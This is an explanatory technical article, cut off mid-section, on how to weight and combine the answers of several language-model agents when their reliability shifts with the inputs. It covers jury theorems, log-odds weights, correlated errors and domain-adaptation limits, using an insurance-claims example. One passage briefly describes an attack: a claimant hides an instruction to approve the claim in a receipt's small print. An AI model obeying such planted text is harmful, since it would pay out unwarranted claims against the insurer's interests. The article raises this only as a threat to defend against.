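# Combining disagreeing language-model agents when their reliability changes with the inputs

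## How language-model agents are combined, and what a change of inputs does to them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, so it can answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions. Engineers now often combine several LLMs, or several copies of one, into a single system. A sub-agent, or agent for short, is a language model within such a system that has its own prompt, role or tools and produces one contribution. A pipeline is a system of stages in which each stage's output is the next stage's input.

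Suppose a travel insurer automates its claims. The first stage retrieves the customer's policy and the clauses that look relevant. The second extracts from the customer's letter and receipts what happened, when, and how much it cost. The third checks whether the policy covers the loss, and the fourth decides whether to pay, refuse or hand the file to a person. Coverage is the hard question, so the insurer has three agents check it, but the fourth stage needs a single answer. A combination rule is the procedure that turns several agents' outputs into one. An agent's weight is the number that sets how much its output counts.

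The insurer can set the weights by testing the agents on last year's claims, for which it knows the right answers, but this year's claims will differ. *Good Enough is Better*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes how sub-agents in multi-stage systems of this sort frequently disagree, and how their performance degrades unpredictably when the inputs change.

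### Why the agents disagree

Some disagreement is due to chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and usually draws one at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Developers use this variation by sampling one model several times and pooling the answers. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) calls this self-ensemble and notes that it makes one model more reliable but cannot draw on the strengths of other models.

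Using different models brings in differences in training data, size and design. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much this matters, based on pairs of agents that had to agree on moves across a grid. After adjustment for the models' strength and family, the odds of a disagreement between two copies of one model were 0.60 times the odds for two different models. The difference came from disputes about facts, such as what a cell contained or whether a move was legal (odds ratio 0.66). For disputes about strategy or conventions, there was almost no difference (odds ratio 0.97). *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports a related effect in simulated policy debates, where giving each value perspective its own model reduced what the paper calls artificial consensus. These debates have no answer key, so the result concerns variety and doesn't show whether accuracy improved.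 Different models can also make the same mistake on the same input, called a shared error, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

Giving agents different prompts and roles is an easier way to get variety. *DiscoUQ* (2026) used five agents with prompted roles, including a devil's advocate, an intuitive responder and a systematic verifier, and had each answer independently before a majority vote. Agents may not keep to their roles, though. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including simulated political debates in which role-playing agents drifted back towards the model's default positions. It also cites medical tasks in which the consistency of the answers depended on the design of the prompt, and clinical prediction tasks in which accuracy barely changed with temperature,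 the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its output. These two findings are compatible because random sampling may change which cases a model gets wrong, making its answers less consistent, while leaving the number of errors about the same.

Agents in a pipeline may also receive different evidence. If the retrieval stage passes the exclusion clause to one checking agent but not to another, they will disagree even if they are copies of one model with the same prompt. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) lists differing information sources among the causes of conflict between agents, and adds that different lines of reasoning can produce contradictory conclusions even from identical starting information. Differences in evidence make it harder to weight agents by their record, because an agent's record at the checking stage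 depends partly on the stage that supplied its evidence. The insurer may end up giving an agent more weight because it was given good clauses.

### Rules for turning several answers into one

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for combining models and sorts them by whether the combining happens before any model answers, while the models are generating text, or after they have finished. It separates these methods from collaboration, in which the models have distinct roles. The insurer's pipeline has both, since the roles differ from stage to stage and the three checking agents are an ensemble of equals.

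The simplest rule is the equal-weight vote, in which every agent counts the same and the most frequent answer wins. It needs no test data and has no fitted numbers that could go out of date, though it can still become less accurate if the agents do. Free-text answers seldom match word for word, so Agent-Forest, one of the methods in the survey, measures the overlap in wording and chooses the response most similar to the rest.

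A weighted vote lets some agents count for more. If the agents report probabilities and not just answers, the rule can average those instead:

p(x) = w_1 p_1(x) + w_2 p_2(x) + … + w_M p_M(x)

Here p_m(x) is agent m's list of probabilities for the possible answers to input x, and the weights w_m are non-negative and add up to one. Suppose the three checking agents put the probability that the policy covers the loss at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. In an equal-weight vote, "covered" wins two to one. A plain average gives 0.40, so the answer becomes "not covered". Weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 give 0.505, which changes the answer back to "covered". The choice of weights can therefore change the decision, and existing theory addresses how to choose them when each agent's accuracy is known.

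Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, obtain a model's probabilities by scoring each permitted answer by the probability that the model assigns to its text, then rescaling the scores to add up to one. They acknowledge that this makes the models look overconfident. The method also cannot be used with a service that returns only text. Other methods average the models' probabilities at every token as the text is generated. According to Chen and colleagues, the main obstacle to this is that different models divide text into different tokens, so the entries in their lists of probabilities do not correspond.

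A router is a learned rule that sends each input to one agent, in effect giving that agent all the weight. *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common type that picks the model that did best on similar earlier queries. Routing saves compute because only the chosen model has to run, but the answer can be no better than that model's. Routing also depends heavily on earlier queries, and a new kind of input has few similar ones. Chen and colleagues mark only 8 of the 25 routers in their table as able to generalise to a new domain.

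Finally, language models can do the combining themselves. The agents may read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, or a further model may read all the answers and write a new one. LLM-Blender, an early method of the second kind, trains one model to rank the candidate answers and another to write a final response from the best of them. Neither approach sets explicit weights, so an agent's influence depends on how the model reading its text responds to it. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds* warns that such fusion can fail when the weaker members make correlated errors. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) warns that agents in a discussion may agree briefly by coincidence, then disagree again as they keep revising.

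No rule that picks one of the agents' answers can exceed the oracle accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which at least one agent is right. Synthesis can in principle exceed it, because the model that combines the answers can write one that no agent proposed.

### How the inputs can change

The reference distribution is the mix of inputs on which a developer tested the agents and fitted the weights. The deployment distribution is the mix the system receives in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that is rare or absent in the reference distribution.

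*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two basic cases. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. The paper's example is an image classifier that has learned from dogs on grass and then is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. For the insurer, an example would be receiving photographs of crumpled receipts instead of typed invoices. In semantic or concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer changes. If the insurer rewrites its policy so that strikes count as a valid reason for cancellation, a refusal that was correct last year is now an error, and agents that know only the old wording can all agree on the wrong answer.

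Label shift is narrower because only the proportions of the correct answers change, while the inputs within each answer class look the same as before. For example, a storm may bring a surge of valid claims that look like the valid claims of any other month. Cetinkaya and colleagues produce label shift artificially by adding more and more test items from the class that their models find hardest. They call this adversarial because they deliberately choose the worst class, not because an attacker is involved.

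Other names for a shift describe where the change comes from. A change of subgroups happens when, say, business travellers start to file most of the claims. Cetinkaya and colleagues study this with online comments labelled by demographic group. They also test a change over time, using news headlines, with weights fitted on 2012–2015 and used on 2016–2018. Either change can mix the more basic types, since a new year may bring new wording, new proportions and new rules together. In a deliberate attack, somebody selects the inputs for their effect. For example, a claimant might hide an instruction to approve the claim in the small print of a receipt. An attacker can search for inputs on which all the agents fail at once, and can adapt when the insurer alters the weights.

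In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested whether shifts in ordinary users' requests are large enough to affect performance. They used real requests sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned fairly small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on requests from one period, user group or place, and tested them on requests from another. They compared each with a matched model fine-tuned on requests from the same source as the test requests, and GPT-4o judged which response was better. The mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37% when the period differed, lost 87% and won 2% when the user group differed, and lost 88% and won 1% when the place differed.

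These figures count lost comparisons, not drops in accuracy, and they concern fine-tuned models rather than fitted weights. Still, they suggest that the size of a shift may not predict the damage it does. On MAUVE, a measure of overlap between two collections of text on which lower values mean more shift, user groups differed slightly less (0.61) than time periods did (0.54), yet the loss rate was about twice as high for user groups. The design may explain part of this, since the two models in the comparisons over time shared early months of training data.

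A change within a pipeline can also shift the inputs to its later stages. Suppose the insurer replaces its extraction model with a better one that writes longer summaries. The customers and their claims are the same, but the checking agents now read a kind of text that nobody tested them on, and their old weights may no longer suit them. This can happen even when the new extractor makes fewer errors, so it is a separate problem from errors spreading between stages. The closest experiment is a synthetic one by Cetinkaya and colleagues, in which models had to find a single letter among 500 filler tokens. The researchers fitted the weights with the letter at the end of the sequence and tested them with it in the middle. A longer summary could move an important clause in roughly the same way. However, the experiment had only one stage and an artificial task. The researchers also replaced one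 of their usual eight models because it resisted the change too well, so the experiment cannot show how common the problem is.

### The problem in symbols

Let P be the reference distribution and Q the deployment distribution. The accuracy of agent i on P is

x_i(P) = the probability that agent i answers correctly when the input comes from P.

A developer estimates these accuracies, and perhaps also how often the agents err together, from a sample of P, and uses that sample to fit a set of weights w(P). The system then runs on Q, where the accuracies are x_i(Q) and different weights might be best. The question is how much accuracy the system loses by using w(P) on Q, and whether anyone could predict that loss. Even without a shift, weights fitted on a small sample will partly reflect chance variation in that sample.

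It helps to split the inputs into kinds. Let P_k be the share of kind k in P, and a_ik the accuracy of agent i on that kind. Then

x_i(P) = P_1 a_i1 + P_2 a_i2 + … + P_K a_iK.

If the shift changes only the share of each kind of input, as in label shift, the accuracies a_ik stay the same, and the developer's only error is averaging them with the old shares. The ranking of two agents can then reverse only if each is better than the other on some kind of input. If the inputs within a kind change, or their correct answers do, the a_ik change too, and the old test data may be useless for estimating their new values.

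The ranking of models can reverse when the inputs change. Cetinkaya and colleagues report the accuracy of eight models at increasing levels of label shift on SST-5, a collection of film reviews with five grades from very negative to very positive. On the original mix, Phi-4 scored 51.3% and Mistral-7B scored 39.4%, the lowest of the eight. When every test review belonged to the hardest class, Phi-4 scored 16.3%, the lowest, and Mistral-7B scored 35.3%, narrowly the highest. By the formula above, the two models are equally accurate when reviews of the hardest class have replaced slightly less than two fifths of the original mix, and the reported figures on either side of that point agree. The result at the extreme end calls for some caution, because when all the reviews share one correct label, a model that gave that label to everything would score 100%. Mistral-7B's resilience may therefore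 owe more to a habit of choosing that grade than to skill at reading reviews. The cause matters little for setting the weights, because a developer who relied on the original ranking would have favored the wrong model either way.

A change of language can also change which models give higher scores. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models score the same software work with prompts in eight languages. Of the 15 pairs of models, 7 changed order between languages. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o's scores averaged 35.63 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.25 points lower in Spanish. A model that gives higher scores is not necessarily more accurate, but the change would also affect any pipeline that uses such a model to choose among answers.

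The agents' ranking is a convenient but incomplete warning sign. Two nearly equal agents can swap places without making the combined answers worse. The ranking can also stay the same while every agent gets worse on the same inputs, in which case no choice of weights will recover the lost answers.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none is sufficient alone. Mathematical results are exact, but they depend on assumptions about the agents' errors and the shift in inputs that a real system may violate. Counts of errors shared by existing models test some of those assumptions, though only on the questions the researchers chose. Experiments that fit weights on one distribution and score them on another are the most direct test, but a success on film reviews may not carry over to insurance claims. Experiments that plant errors in pipelines show how a fault travels from stage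 to stage, although planted faults may not resemble the ones that arise in use. An assessment of a working system uses real stages and real inputs but covers only one case.

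## Theory: the best weights when each agent's accuracy is known

Suppose for now that the insurer knows exactly how accurate each checking agent is, and that this year's claims resemble last year's. Choosing the weights is then a probability problem. Its solution shows which quantities the best weights depend on, and therefore which changes in the inputs can make them wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

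The oldest result is for equal weights. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analysed groups that decide by majority. The modern form of his jury theorem assumes that the question has two possible answers, that every voter is right with the same probability p, and that the voters are independent, meaning one voter's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows.

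Three agents with p = 0.7 are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. This rises to 0.837 with five such agents and 0.938 with thirteen. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a general bound of exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²) on the probability that the majority of N agents errs. The bound is loose for small groups (for thirteen agents it is 0.35, while the true error rate is 0.06), but it shows that the error shrinks exponentially with N.

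When each agent's accuracy p is below one half, majority voting reduces accuracy. Three independent agents with p = 0.4 produce a correct majority only 35% of the time, and adding agents lowers that figure further. So if a new kind of claim pushed all the insurer's agents below one half, voting would make the loss of accuracy worse.

### From accuracy to weight

When agents differ in accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the weights. Suppose that "covered" and "not covered" are equally likely before anyone votes, and that agent i is right with probability x_i whichever of them is true. A vote for "covered" from this agent is then x_i/(1 − x_i) times as likely if the policy covers the loss as if it does not. Because the agents are independent, these ratios multiply. If agents 1 and 2 vote "covered" and agent 3 votes "not covered", the odds in favour of "covered" are

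x_1/(1 − x_1) × x_2/(1 − x_2) × (1 − x_3)/x_3.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each agent adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

w_i = ln( x_i / (1 − x_i) ).

This quantity is the log-odds of the agent's accuracy. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in the 1980s that a vote weighted this way is the best rule for groups deciding between two options. An agent with accuracy 0.5 gets a weight of 0, one with 0.7 gets 0.85, one with 0.9 gets 2.20 and one with 0.99 gets 4.60. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the agent's vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer. No other rule that uses only the votes can be more accurate, because this one always picks the more probable answer given the votes.

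Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the result to questions with K options under the name Optimal Weight. An agent now gives the right answer with probability x_i and each particular wrong answer with probability (1 − x_i)/(K − 1). The same steps lead to

w_i = ln( (K − 1) x_i / (1 − x_i) ).

With K answer options, an agent's weight is zero when its accuracy is 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess. An agent that is right 40% of the time should get a weight of −0.41 on a yes-or-no question but +0.69 on a question with four options.

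Ai and colleagues simulated 10,000 questions and four independent agents with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With two options, the equal-weight vote scored 85.1%, the best single agent 90.3% and the optimal weights 91.4%. With ten options, the equal-weight vote scored 95.5% and the optimal weights 96.8%. When there are more options, independent errors are spread over more wrong answers, so a wrong answer seldom gets enough votes to win and weighting improves accuracy less. Real agents may tend to choose the same wrong answer, in which case extra options help less.

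### What the rule assumes

The rule requires the agents' true accuracies, but a developer has only estimates, and sometimes has no correct answers to base them on. It also requires that each option is equally likely to be right and that each agent's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. Ai and colleagues meet these last two conditions by randomly shuffling the options' labels for every question. Shuffling works only if the order of the options does not affect an agent's answer. On a two-option task about which mothers would drop out of a health information programme, GPT-4o chose the first option 49.7% of the time, close to the half expected under shuffling. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 76.2% of the time, and a small Qwen model 21.3%.

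Shuffling also discards what the developer knows about how common each answer is. If 90% of last year's claims were covered, Bayes' rule would add ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to the score for "covered", as much as the vote of an agent with accuracy 0.9. Ai and colleagues prove that shuffling does not reduce worst-case performance when the developer knows nothing about these proportions. A developer who knows them can do better by using them, at least until label shift makes the old proportions wrong.

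Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because some questions are harder than others for every agent. In an appendix, Ai and colleagues therefore give each question an easiness α and each agent an ability β_i, and assume that the formula above gives the agent a weight of α × β_i on that question. The best weights are then the abilities β_i, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions, so a shift that only lowered α would leave them unchanged. For example, halving α would lower two agents' accuracies on a yes-or-no question from 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.75 and 0.60, but the ratio of their weights would stay the same. The best weights can change when a shift hurts some agents much more than others.

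An equal-weight vote is optimal when all the agents are equally accurate and better than chance, so it is the natural choice for several samples from one model. It can also be optimal when the agents' accuracies differ, because different weights can select the same option in every vote. With three agents and two options, the optimal weights produce the same decisions as equal weights unless one weight is negative or one exceeds the other two combined.

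If one weight exceeds all the others combined, the combined answer always matches the strongest agent's, and the insurer could switch the rest off. With two other agents of accuracy 0.7, this happens once the strongest agent's accuracy exceeds about 0.845 on yes-or-no questions, or about 0.942 on questions with four options. With four other such agents, the threshold on yes-or-no questions rises to about 0.967.

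### When the strong agent stops being strong

If the insurer's three checking agents are independent and have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.69, less than the strong agent's, so the weighted vote always matches the strong agent's answer and is right 90% of the time.

In an equal-weight vote, a right answer from the strong agent wins unless both others are wrong (probability 0.09), and a wrong answer from it loses only if both others are right (probability 0.49). The accuracy is

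0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.868.

The weights therefore raise the insurer's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Suppose that a batch of unfamiliar claims, perhaps in a new language, cuts the strong agent's accuracy to 0.5 and leaves the others at 0.7. With the old weights, the system still gives the strong agent's answer, so its accuracy falls to 0.50. The equal-weight vote has an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.70.

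| Strong agent's accuracy on the new inputs | Old weights | Equal-weight vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.868 |
| 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.784 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.700 |

The two rules are equally accurate when the strong agent's accuracy is about 0.845. At that point its correct weight equals the other two combined, so above it the strong agent should decide alone. Between 0.5 and 0.845, the equal-weight vote is the best possible rule, and even perfectly refitted weights would not improve on it.

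A small gain on familiar inputs can therefore come with a large risk on unfamiliar ones. The old weights gain an average of 0.032 per familiar claim and lose 0.20 per unfamiliar one, so in deployment on a mix of the two, they do better overall only if unfamiliar claims make up less than about 14% of the total.

The example assumes that the strong agent fails badly, and it does not show how often this happens. If unfamiliar claims cut the two weaker agents to 0.5 and spared the strong one, the equal-weight vote would fall to 0.70 while the old weights stayed at 0.90. An equal-weight vote protects against the failure of an agent with a good record, but it can lower accuracy when that agent remains reliable. Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on which agents tend to fail when the inputs change, which cannot be determined by arithmetic alone.

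### When agents fail together

In all the calculations so far, the agents' errors were independent. To see what happens when they aren't, let every agent have accuracy p, and let r be the correlation between any two agents' correctness. When r is 1, the agents are always right or wrong together.

Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance r p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of the N scores is made up of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average, which is the share of agents that are right:

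variance = p(1 − p) (1 + (N − 1) r) / N.

For independent agents it would be p(1 − p)/N. A correlated group therefore varies as much as a smaller independent group, whose size is the effective number of voters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) r).

With r = 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7 independent agents, and a hundred count as 3.3. The count never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.33 here. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that at r = 0.9, any number of agents counts as about 1.1.

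r can be positive even when agents don't influence one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič consider repeated samples from one model, which are independent once the question is fixed. If the model's chance of being right on question k is p_k, then r equals the variance of p_k across questions divided by p(1 − p), where p is now the average of the p_k. The correlation between samples therefore measures how much the questions vary in difficulty.

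*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows how much less accurate a majority vote can be when the agents' accuracy varies between questions. If fourteen independent agents each have accuracy 0.7 on every question, the majority is right 93.8% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip. If the agents instead have accuracy 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, their average accuracy is still 0.7, but the majority is right only 76.5% of the time, even though the correlation between agents' correctness is just 0.17. A developer who knew the agents' average accuracy and relied on Condorcet's theorem would overestimate the system's accuracy by 17 percentage points.

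The effective number is also a limited guide. In that mixture it can never exceed 5.8, yet the majority's accuracy would still approach 1 as agents were added, because each agent is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. Accuracy would rise very slowly, however, and the majority would need nearly 7,000 agents to reach 95% on the harder half of the questions.

Positive correlation does not always make a majority vote less accurate. Sasahara and colleagues give an example with three agents of accuracy 0.7 and a correlation of about 0.52. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two on 30%, and none on 20%. The majority is therefore right 80% of the time, slightly better than the 78.4% of independent agents, because the errors are concentrated on questions that the vote would have lost anyway. A majority's accuracy depends on how often more than half of the agents fail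 at once, which r alone does not determine.

Correlated errors can also make the log-odds weights suboptimal, because the weights count each vote as independent evidence. Suppose that one agent has accuracy 0.8 and three others are exact copies of each other with accuracy 0.7, so their three votes carry only as much information as one. The copies' weights add up to 2.54, against 1.39 for the better agent, so they always overrule it and the system is right 70% of the time instead of 80%.

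### An error that more agents cannot remove

With unlimited samples from one model, voting always selects the answer the model gives most often. The accuracy of voting therefore settles at the share of questions on which that answer is right. On the other questions, extra samples only make a wrong answer more likely to win. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 openly available models in teams of up to 30 on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their predictions, which assumed independent samples, matched the voting results to within half a percentage point on average.

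Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit for a large collection of different models. They assign each model j a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j.

All the models share the random number U, which can be read as how easy the question is for models in general. Each model j also has its own random number ξ_j, and both U and ξ_j follow the standard normal distribution. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold set to give it the right overall accuracy. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, controls how much U affects the score.

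Once U is fixed, the errors are independent, so among infinitely many models an exact share will err. If that share is more than half, the votes point to the wrong answer. For models that all have accuracy α, this happens with probability

error floor = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With α = 0.7, one model errs on 30% of questions. Infinitely many models would still err on about 5% if ρ is 0.1, 17% if ρ is 0.3 and 24% if ρ is 0.55. The last value is the average that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for twelve models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that they had recast in yes-or-no form. (ρ is a correlation between hidden scores and is larger than the r of the previous formulas. At this accuracy, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to an r of about 0.36.)

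No other rule for combining the answers would lower the floor, because the models are interchangeable and the majority vote already makes the best use of their answers. The floor's exact height depends on the bell-shaped distribution of U, which guarantees that there are some questions most models get wrong. The mixture of 0.51 and 0.89 had no such questions and therefore no floor. The bell shape looks reasonable for the medical questions, where the fitted model closely reproduced how often a given number of the twelve language models failed at once. Real models also differ in accuracy, and some pairs are more correlated than others, so the formula illustrates a limit but predicts a particular system's error poorly.

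### Why the most accurate agents may not make the best team

If the insurer can afford only three agents out of ten, Turkmen and colleagues prove that the three most accurate are the best choice, provided the agents are independent and the questions are yes-or-no. The proof relies on the fact that a developer can always imitate a weaker agent by adding noise to a stronger one. For example, flipping a third of the answers at random turns an agent that errs 20% of the time into one that errs 40% of the time. The three most accurate agents can therefore match the performance of any weaker team.

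The argument fails when agents share errors. Suppose the three best agents each have accuracy 0.8 but err on the same claims, so their vote is also right 80% of the time. Replacing two of them with independent agents of accuracy 0.75 raises the vote's accuracy to 86%.

On MedMCQA, Turkmen and colleagues compared teams of the most accurate models with teams built by repeatedly adding the model whose answers supplied the most new information about the correct answer. With five models, the error was 17.0% when models were chosen for accuracy and 16.3% when they were chosen for new information. In a representative run, the early picks by accuracy included four OpenAI models, whereas the better team had two from OpenAI and one each from three other developers. The difference in error is small, and the fitting and test questions came from the same distribution, so the result doesn't show whether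 the better team would stay better if the distribution shifted.

Rewarding accuracy while penalising any overlap in answers did not work. The method soon picked models with accuracies of 66% and 67%, and its error levelled off at about 17.3%. Correct answers overlap too, so the method partly penalised models for being correct.

Shared errors can even be useful when their pattern is known. Suppose agents A and B are independent with accuracy 0.8, and agent C errs exactly when only one of A and B errs. Then either no agent errs or exactly two do, so a unanimous answer is right, and when one agent disagrees with the other two, that agent is right. A rule based on this pattern never fails, while the majority is right only 64% of the time. The case is artificial, but it proves that individual accuracies alone cannot determine the best rule when agents depend on each other. The rule is also risky,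 because it would perform badly on new inputs that broke the pattern.

Learning such patterns takes a lot of data. The combination rule that Turkmen and colleagues used looks up how often each pattern of yes and no votes went with each correct answer. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had 8,000 items from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for estimating them. The error rose from 14.1% with the best six models to about 17.1% with all thirteen, which the researchers attribute largely to patterns that were rare or absent in the fitting data. A single weight per agent captures little of what matters about shared errors, but a developer can estimate it from a few hundred answers.

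### Disagreement in a reliable panel

An operator who watches agents vote might take frequent splits as a sign that the system is failing. In a mathematical analysis from September 2026, Sasahara and colleagues show that splits are to be expected even under Condorcet's ideal conditions. They call a panel visibly divided when at least two agents vote on each side. For N independent agents with accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, the probability of this is

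1 − q^(N−1) (Np + q) − p^(N−1) (Nq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one agent is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink towards zero as N grows, for any accuracy below 1. With twenty agents of accuracy 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is visibly divided on 61% of questions.

As the panel grows, the probability of a correct majority and the probability of a visible split both approach 1, and each agent's accuracy p determines which does so faster. When p is at least 0.8, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. When p is below 0.8, a split becomes more likely once the panel is large enough, from six agents at p = 0.6 and from fourteen at p = 0.7. A split panel can still have a correct majority, so this does not mean that divided panels are usually wrong.

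A narrow vote is still weaker evidence than a wide one. With fourteen agents of accuracy 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. The 84.5% matches the break-even accuracy in the three-agent example because the evidence in both cases equals two votes from agents of accuracy 0.7. If the agents are independent, an insurer could reasonably send 8-to-6 claims to a person and pay 13-to-1 claims automatically.

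If the agents' errors are not independent, near-unanimity is less reassuring. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of fourteen agents with the same kind of hidden shared factor as in the error floor. At a ρ of 0.5, the share of questions with visible splits fell from 95% to 63%, and all fourteen agents were wrong together on about one question in 66, compared with one in twenty million for independent agents. Fewer splits than the formula predicts can therefore indicate shared errors, and an operator can count splits without knowing any correct answers. But uneven question difficulty also reduces splits. In the mixture of 0.51 and 0.89, the panel splits on only 73% of questions even though the agents are independent on each one.

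## Theory: what can be guaranteed when the inputs change

The log-odds weights are optimal only while the agents' accuracies match the values used in the formula. This year's claims may differ from last year's. If nobody has labelled the new claims with the right answers, the insurer can guarantee that the old weights still work, or find a rule guaranteed to work whether or not they do, only by assuming something about how the new claims relate to the old ones.

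### Why no rule is safe without labels or assumptions

Suppose that agents A and B answer a batch of new yes-or-no claims and disagree on 20% of them. Consider two cases, one where A is right on every disagreement and one where B is. The claims, the agents' answers and last year's test data are identical in both cases, so any rule makes the same choices in both. If the rule sides with A on a share s of the disagreements, it errs on 1 − s of them in the first case and s of them in the second. One of these shares is at least a half, so in one case the rule errs on at least 10% of all the claims. If the agents are right whenever they agree, tossing a coin for each disagreement gives an expected error of 10% in either case, which is the lowest worst-case error any rule can achieve.

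A third agent would not break the tie, because its vote for A could also be right in one world and wrong in the other. A's good record on last year's disagreements is a reason to trust A only if the record carries over to the new claims, and that is uncertain. But labeling a few of the new claims helps a lot. If A is right on 70% of the new disagreements, a reviewer who checks 25 of them at random will find A ahead of B about 98% of the time.

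In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved results of this kind for machine learning in general. Their learner receives labelled examples from the reference distribution and unlabelled ones from the deployment distribution. They considered three assumptions that might make learning possible: the shift is a covariate shift, the two sets of inputs look alike, and one rule of the permitted type does well on both. (For a developer fitting weights, the last assumption means that one set of weights suits both last year's claims and this year's.) They proved that covariate shift plus either one of the other assumptions is not enough, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

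In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The reference inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The learner can choose any cut-off and label everything below it 1 and the rest 0. No point changes its label, so this is covariate shift. The two sets interleave, so with enough points every interval contains nearly the same share of each. Yet with six points in each set, any cut-off that fits the reference labels perfectly is wrong on at least five of the six deployment points.

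The example is contrived, but the difficulty is real for text. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input rarely appears in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is compatible with covariate shift. An insurer can safely assume that identical letters deserve the same decision, but this rarely helps because two letters are almost never identical.

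An older result shows which part of the risk a developer can measure. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates it, the error of any fixed rule on the new inputs is at most the sum of three terms:

error on the old inputs + distance between old and new inputs + disagreement between old and new right answers.

The distance between the old and new inputs is twice the largest change in any set's share of the inputs. Suppose a weighted vote erred on 10% of last year's claims, no set of claims has changed its share by more than 5 percentage points, and the right answer has changed for 5% of claims. This year's error is then at most 10% (last year's error) + 10% (the distance) + 5% (the changed answers) = 25%. The insurer can measure last year's error from last year's labels. It can estimate a version of the distance without new labels by training a classifier to tell old claims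 from new ones and measuring how well it separates them. Measuring how many answers have changed requires new labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that neither the distance term nor the changed-answers term can be dropped, even for a learner that studies the unlabelled inputs.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) considers methods that learn from the reference data alone how to encode inputs for a later predictor. If such an encoding is useful on some new distribution, there are infinitely many others on which it is worse than ignoring the input. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, show that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled,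 which makes them easier to collect, but a learner would still need a very large number for letters to an insurer because the set of possible letters is enormous.

These are all worst-case results. They imply that any guarantee must rely on labels or on an assumption that may be false in deployment, but not that old weights usually fail. Ben-David and colleagues remark that adaptation clearly works in practice.

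### Weights that follow each agent's home ground

One useful assumption is that the developer knows which inputs each agent is reliable on. Suppose agent i has an average loss of at most some small ε on inputs from its own source distribution D_i, and the deployment distribution is a mixture of these sources in proportions λ_1, …, λ_k. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) studies how to combine the agents in this case.

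Their simplest example has two possible inputs, a and b. The right output is 1 for a and 0 for b. One agent has only ever seen a and always outputs 1, and the other has only ever seen b and always outputs 0. Each is perfect on its own source. Now let a and b be equally common in deployment, and give the first agent a fixed weight z and the second 1 − z. The combined output is z for every input, so the absolute error is 1 − z on a and z on b. The average is

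½(1 − z) + ½z = ½,

whatever the value of z. No fixed mixture of two perfect specialists does better than always answering one half.

The remedy is to let the weights depend on the input:

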